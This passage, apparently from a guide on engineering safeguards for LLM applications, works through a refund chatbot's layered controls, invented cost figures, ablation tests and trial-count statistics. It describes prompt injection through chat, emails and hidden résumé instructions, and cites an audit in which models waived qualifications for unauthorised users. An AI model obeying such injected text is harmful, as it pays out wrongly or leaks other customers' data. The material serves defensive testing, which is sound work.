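A sensible first step is to list who can add text to the model's input and what they might gain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do this for a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions and files returns. They consider attacks through the retailer's own documents unlikely, except for product reviews, partly because the company could probably identify the employee responsible. Most of the danger comes from the chat itself. A customer might try to return somebody else's order, or get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and post a screenshot. An attacker might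 also trick an honest customer into pasting in a harmful prompt. The refund assistant also reads emails from strangers, which are another source of hostile text.

### The completed control table

The next step is to check what each family of controls does about each of the eight failure modes. The table assumes the fixed refund process described earlier, in which the model returns only an order, an item and a reason, and code does the rest. "Prevents" means the failure can't happen if the code and the records are correct. "Detects" means the control catches some cases, before or after the harm. "Reduces" means the control makes the failure rarer or less harmful.

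| Failure mode | Prompt | Validator | Tool | Authorisation | Human review | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False content | Reduces | Detects | Prevents, where code inserts the fact | – | Detects | False answers on subjects without a template |
| Malformed output | Reduces | Prevents | Reduces | – | – | Well-formed calls with wrong values |
| Wrong tool or argument | Reduces | Detects | Prevents wrong amounts and accounts | – | Detects | The wrong one of two similar items |
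| Action beyond authority | Reduces | – | Reduces | Prevents | Detects | Stolen logins, mistakes in the policy |
| Prompt injection | Reduces | Detects | Reduces | Reduces | Detects | Lies about the attacker's own order |
| Data leakage | Reduces | Detects | Reduces | Prevents look-ups of other customers' orders | Detects | Stolen logins, data in logs |
| Tool malfunction | – | Detects | Prevents double payment after a time-out | – | Detects | Outages, wrong records |
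| Change of behaviour after a model update | – | Detects | Reduces | Reduces | Detects | Small shifts in cases that nobody tests |

Only ordinary code, not prompts, earns a "prevents" in this table. The rows for prompt injection and model updates have no "prevents". For prompt injection, the shop has to rely on limiting what a successful attack can achieve. For model updates, the most useful control is to keep a fixed version of the model and test the next one before switching, which doesn't belong to any of the five columns.

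The human review column looks stronger than it is, because the same few members of staff stand behind all seven entries.

### A month of 10,000 requests

The table doesn't tell the shop how many wrong refunds get through. For that it needs numbers, and all the numbers in this example are invented. In one month the shop receives 10,000 refund requests, each for an item costing at most $200. Paying would be right in 9,400 cases. The other 600 would lead to a wrong refund if nothing stopped them:

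- 100 concern somebody else's order;
- 200 are late, or repeat a claim that the shop has already paid;
- 200 contain no complaint, only a question or a change of mind;
- 40 deserve a refund, but the model picks the wrong item;
- 60 are convincing lies about damage.

Each row below gives the number of requests still on their way to payment, except the last three, which give the number paid.

| Stage | Somebody else's order | Late or repeat | No complaint | Wrong item | False damage | All wrong | Good |
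|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 100 | 200 | 200 | 40 | 60 | 600 | 9,400 |
| After the model reads the message | 100 | 200 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 420 | 9,280 |
| After the ownership check | 0 | 200 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 320 | 9,220 |
| After the refund rules in code | 0 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 124 | 9,200 |
| Paid because the LLM judge approves | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 54 | 74 | 8,924 |
| Paid after staff review | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 260 |
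| Total paid | 0 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 57 | 84 | 9,184 |

The shop pays 84 wrong refunds, which cost it about $5,400 at $64 each. It also turns away 216 customers who should have received refunds and makes another 260 wait for staff. The four late or repeat claims get through because the order database contains a wrong delivery date, and no later layer has a more accurate one.

The judge stops 50 of the 124 wrong refunds that reach it, but staff then approve 10 of those 50 by mistake. The judge therefore prevents 40 wrong refunds, worth $2,560. It costs about $1,400, at $4 per review and one cent per check, so it is worth including.

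### Which control should the shop add next?

Suppose the shop can afford one more control. The options below are again invented, and each row adds one control to the original set.

| Added control | Wrong refunds paid | Effect on honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | – |
| A second LLM judge | 75 | 268 more wait for staff |
| The customer confirms the item and the reason before payment | 68 | 20 give up |
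| Staff review an account's third damage claim in 90 days | 60 | 40 wait for staff |
| A photo with every damage claim | 47 | 90 give up |

The second judge helps least. It flags only 11 of the remaining 74 wrong refunds, and staff reject nine of those. This saves $576 but costs about $1,200, mostly for reviewing good requests. The first judge caught 40% of the wrong refunds it saw, and at that rate the second would flag about 30, of which staff would reject 24. It flags fewer because 54 of the 74 are based on lies that read exactly like honest complaints, and four depend on a date that neither judge can check.

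Requiring a photo prevents the most wrong refunds because it brings in new evidence, but it may not be the best choice. It saves the shop about $2,400, while 90 honest customers lose refunds worth about $5,800. Generated or copied pictures could also make it less effective over time. Reviewing repeated claims is probably better for a shop of this size. The 70 reviews cost $280 and prevent 24 wrong refunds worth $1,536.

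The shop doesn't know which complaints are lies, so it has to estimate these totals by investigating a random sample of paid refunds. With 84 wrong refunds among 9,268, a sample of 500 would contain only four or five, so small improvements would be hard to detect.

### Testing the stack by taking it apart

Before launch, the shop can run labelled requests through the complete system, connected to a test copy of the payment service. Pan and colleagues advise testing ordinary conditions first, then edge cases with ambiguous instructions, tools that partly fail or hostile text in retrieved documents. They would record whether the agent finished the task, respected its permissions and held back when it should have.

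Testing each layer separately helps to locate faults, but only a test of the whole stack shows how the layers work together. To find out what a layer contributes, the shop can remove it, run the same requests again and compare the totals. For the invented month, the results would be:

| Layer removed | Wrong refunds paid | Good refunds paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 9,184 |
| Ownership check | 184 | 9,244 |
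| Refund rules in code | 280 | 9,204 |
| LLM judge, and the reviews it triggers | 124 | 9,200 |
| Staff review, with flagged requests refused | 74 | 8,924 |

Staff review allows 260 good refunds that the judge would otherwise have blocked. Removing it reduces the number of wrong refunds, so staff review would look harmful in a test that counted only those.

Removing one layer at a time can also make a useful backup look worthless. If both the refund tool and the payment service enforce the $200 limit, removing either one changes nothing because the other still blocks larger refunds, but removing both could let costly refunds through. The shop should therefore also test removing all the layers that guard against the same failure at once.

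### Scoring harm and useful work together

A hiring audit from November 2026 shows why a test needs both scores. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four open-weight models screen résumés. They then had unauthorised users ask the models to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate, and they changed the set-up one step at a time.

With only the hiring rule in the prompt, the models complied 65% of the time. Either a ban on all such changes or a list of which users could make them cut this to 6%. Marking the user's text by replacing the spaces between words with a special character cut the rate to about 1%.

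The ban and the permission list look equally good against attacks, but the ban also blocks exceptions that an administrator is entitled to make. With both permissions and marking, three of the four models carried out every authorised request. The models received the permissions only as text, and Roy and colleagues say the application itself must enforce them for important actions.

Instructions hidden in résumés were harder to stop. Combining a warning with marking made two models follow them much less often, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following them. A team that used this method without testing it on its own model could have very little protection.

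The audit also compared decisions with the reasons given for them. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a decision, the justification contained new problems, such as a claim that a missing qualification was met. For the refund assistant, a test should compare the reason the model returns with the customer's message, because code will act on that reason.

Roy and colleagues used fixed attacks and synthetic résumés. They also tested screening quality separately from the permissions, so the audit doesn't show whether the added controls made ordinary judgements worse.

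### Running the same request again

Models can answer the same request differently, so one run per test isn't enough. In the audit's screening-quality tests, each model judged each résumé 20 times. Even repeated runs can miss a change if they record only a coarse result, such as whether the candidate was shortlisted. When three required qualifications were removed from a software engineer's résumé, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time.

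FINOS warns that this variability makes ordinary regression tests unreliable. These tests check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work, but a fault may vanish on the next run, and a small improvement may be chance. The shop can run each reply test repeatedly and set a required pass rate, but it should require deterministic checks to pass every time.

### How many clean tests are enough?

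Suppose a control passes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the shop needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the shop needs about 4,700 in total to support the same claim.

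Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons reporting operations without complications use this rule when they had more than 30 patients. The exact limits are a little lower for small samples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, lists 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

Each trial has to give the stack a chance to fail in the way being measured. To show that the stack misses fewer than 0.1% of improper requests, the shop has to test it on 3,000 improper requests. In the invented month, 3,000 ordinary requests would include only about 180 improper ones.

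The trials also have to be independent. Running 300 requests ten times each doesn't give 3,000 independent trials, because a model that handles a request correctly once will probably do so again. If all ten runs always agreed, the shop would have only 300 independent trials and a limit of 1%.

### What the limit doesn't cover

The 3/*n* limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats the number of trials as one of three conditions for a safety claim. The test inputs must also represent real use, and passing must reflect a general property of the system, not just success on those inputs. Running more trials of the same kind meets neither of these other conditions. If the shop tests in October, and thousands of people ask in December about gifts that somebody else ordered, the October result provides little evidence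 of how the system will handle their requests.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption. If each new wording has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 3,000 wordings has a 95% chance that at least one works. That is the same number of tests that lets the shop claim a rate below 0.1%.

Skilled testers can therefore provide evidence that a fixed list of requests can't. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a risky system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless responses in a fixed test for a harm rate of 0.1%. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both systems provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

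### One complete catalogue entry

Once the shop has its results, it should record them where the next developer will look. FINOS's *Model Version Pinning* is a good example of a short published entry, with an identifier, a named threat and a testable requirement that every call to a model in live use specify an explicit version. It doesn't include an owner, error rates or the remaining risk, which depend on the application. The shop could add these to the entry for its ownership check. The example results are again invented.

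| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Action beyond authority: a refund on an order that isn't the customer's |
| Mechanism | Code compares the customer number in the login session with the order's owner |
| Where enforced | In the payment service, in the same step as the payment |
| Owner | Head of the payments team |
| Test | 3,000 attempts on other customers' orders, covering every route to the payment service, guest orders and merged accounts |
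| Miss rate | 0 of 3,000, so below 0.1% with 95% confidence for attempts of this kind |
| False alarm rate | 60 of 9,280 good requests (0.6%), mostly from customers who ordered as guests |
| Stated limit | Doesn't show whether the refund is due or who is using the login |
| Residual risk | A thief with a stolen login can trigger refunds, but only to the original card, at most $200 each and within the daily limit |
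| Retest | After any change to the login, order database, refund tool or payment service |

For a deterministic check like this one, the variety of test cases matters more than their number. Three thousand attempts that differ only in the order number would run the same line of code 3,000 times, while one guest order might expose a mistake.

### Pinning versions and testing again

Pinning a model means using a fixed version instead of whichever version the provider currently offers under a general name. FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning* recommends testing each new version before adopting it, keeping a tested way to return to the old one, and logging which version produced each decision.

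The log matters because the provider may serve a different version from the one requested, as happened with Yang's Opus judge. In 36 of the 50 affected batches, the only sign of the change was the model name attached to each response.

Upgrading to a newer model can also weaken a layer. On Yang's test actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and wrongly flagged four. A shop that upgraded its judge this way without testing it would get far fewer complaints from honest customers, and might not notice that the judge was missing more than four times as many dangerous actions.

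Pinning a model version only postpones the change, because providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). A model's behaviour can also change while its version name stays the same. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, possibly because of an unannounced change at the provider.

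The shop therefore needs a saved set of tests that it can run at any time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a compact set of core tasks and past failures whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or the main documents change. The shop should also rerun its tests when its tools change. It needs to include some fresh requests, because developers may gradually adjust the system to suit the saved ones.

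*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a team can learn from old logs about a change before making it. Suppose the shop wants a stricter rule for suspicious refunds. Where the old and new rules would act the same way, the log already contains the outcome. Where the new rule would end the case, the shop has to decide how to count that. But if the new rule refuses a call and lets the agent try again, the shop can't tell from the log what the agent would do next.

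Zhao and colleagues tested an agent that runs commands on a computer. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether to adopt either of two rules of this last kind. They then restored the saved state at each point where a new rule would have refused a call, and reran only those cases. This led to the same decisions as live tests but took about half as many calls to the agent. The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the new rule in advance.

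To compare two versions of the whole assistant, the shop can measure the share of saved requests whose outcome changes, for example from "pay" to "ask staff". *RADE* (2026) defines this as

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*. If 15 of 500 outcomes change, *D* is 3%, and someone should read those 15 cases, since some may be improvements. Running the old version twice gives a baseline for how much of this is chance. *D* can't reveal a change in the content of a reply. If both versions answer a question about the refund deadline, but the new one gives 60 days instead of 30, the outcome is "answer" both times.
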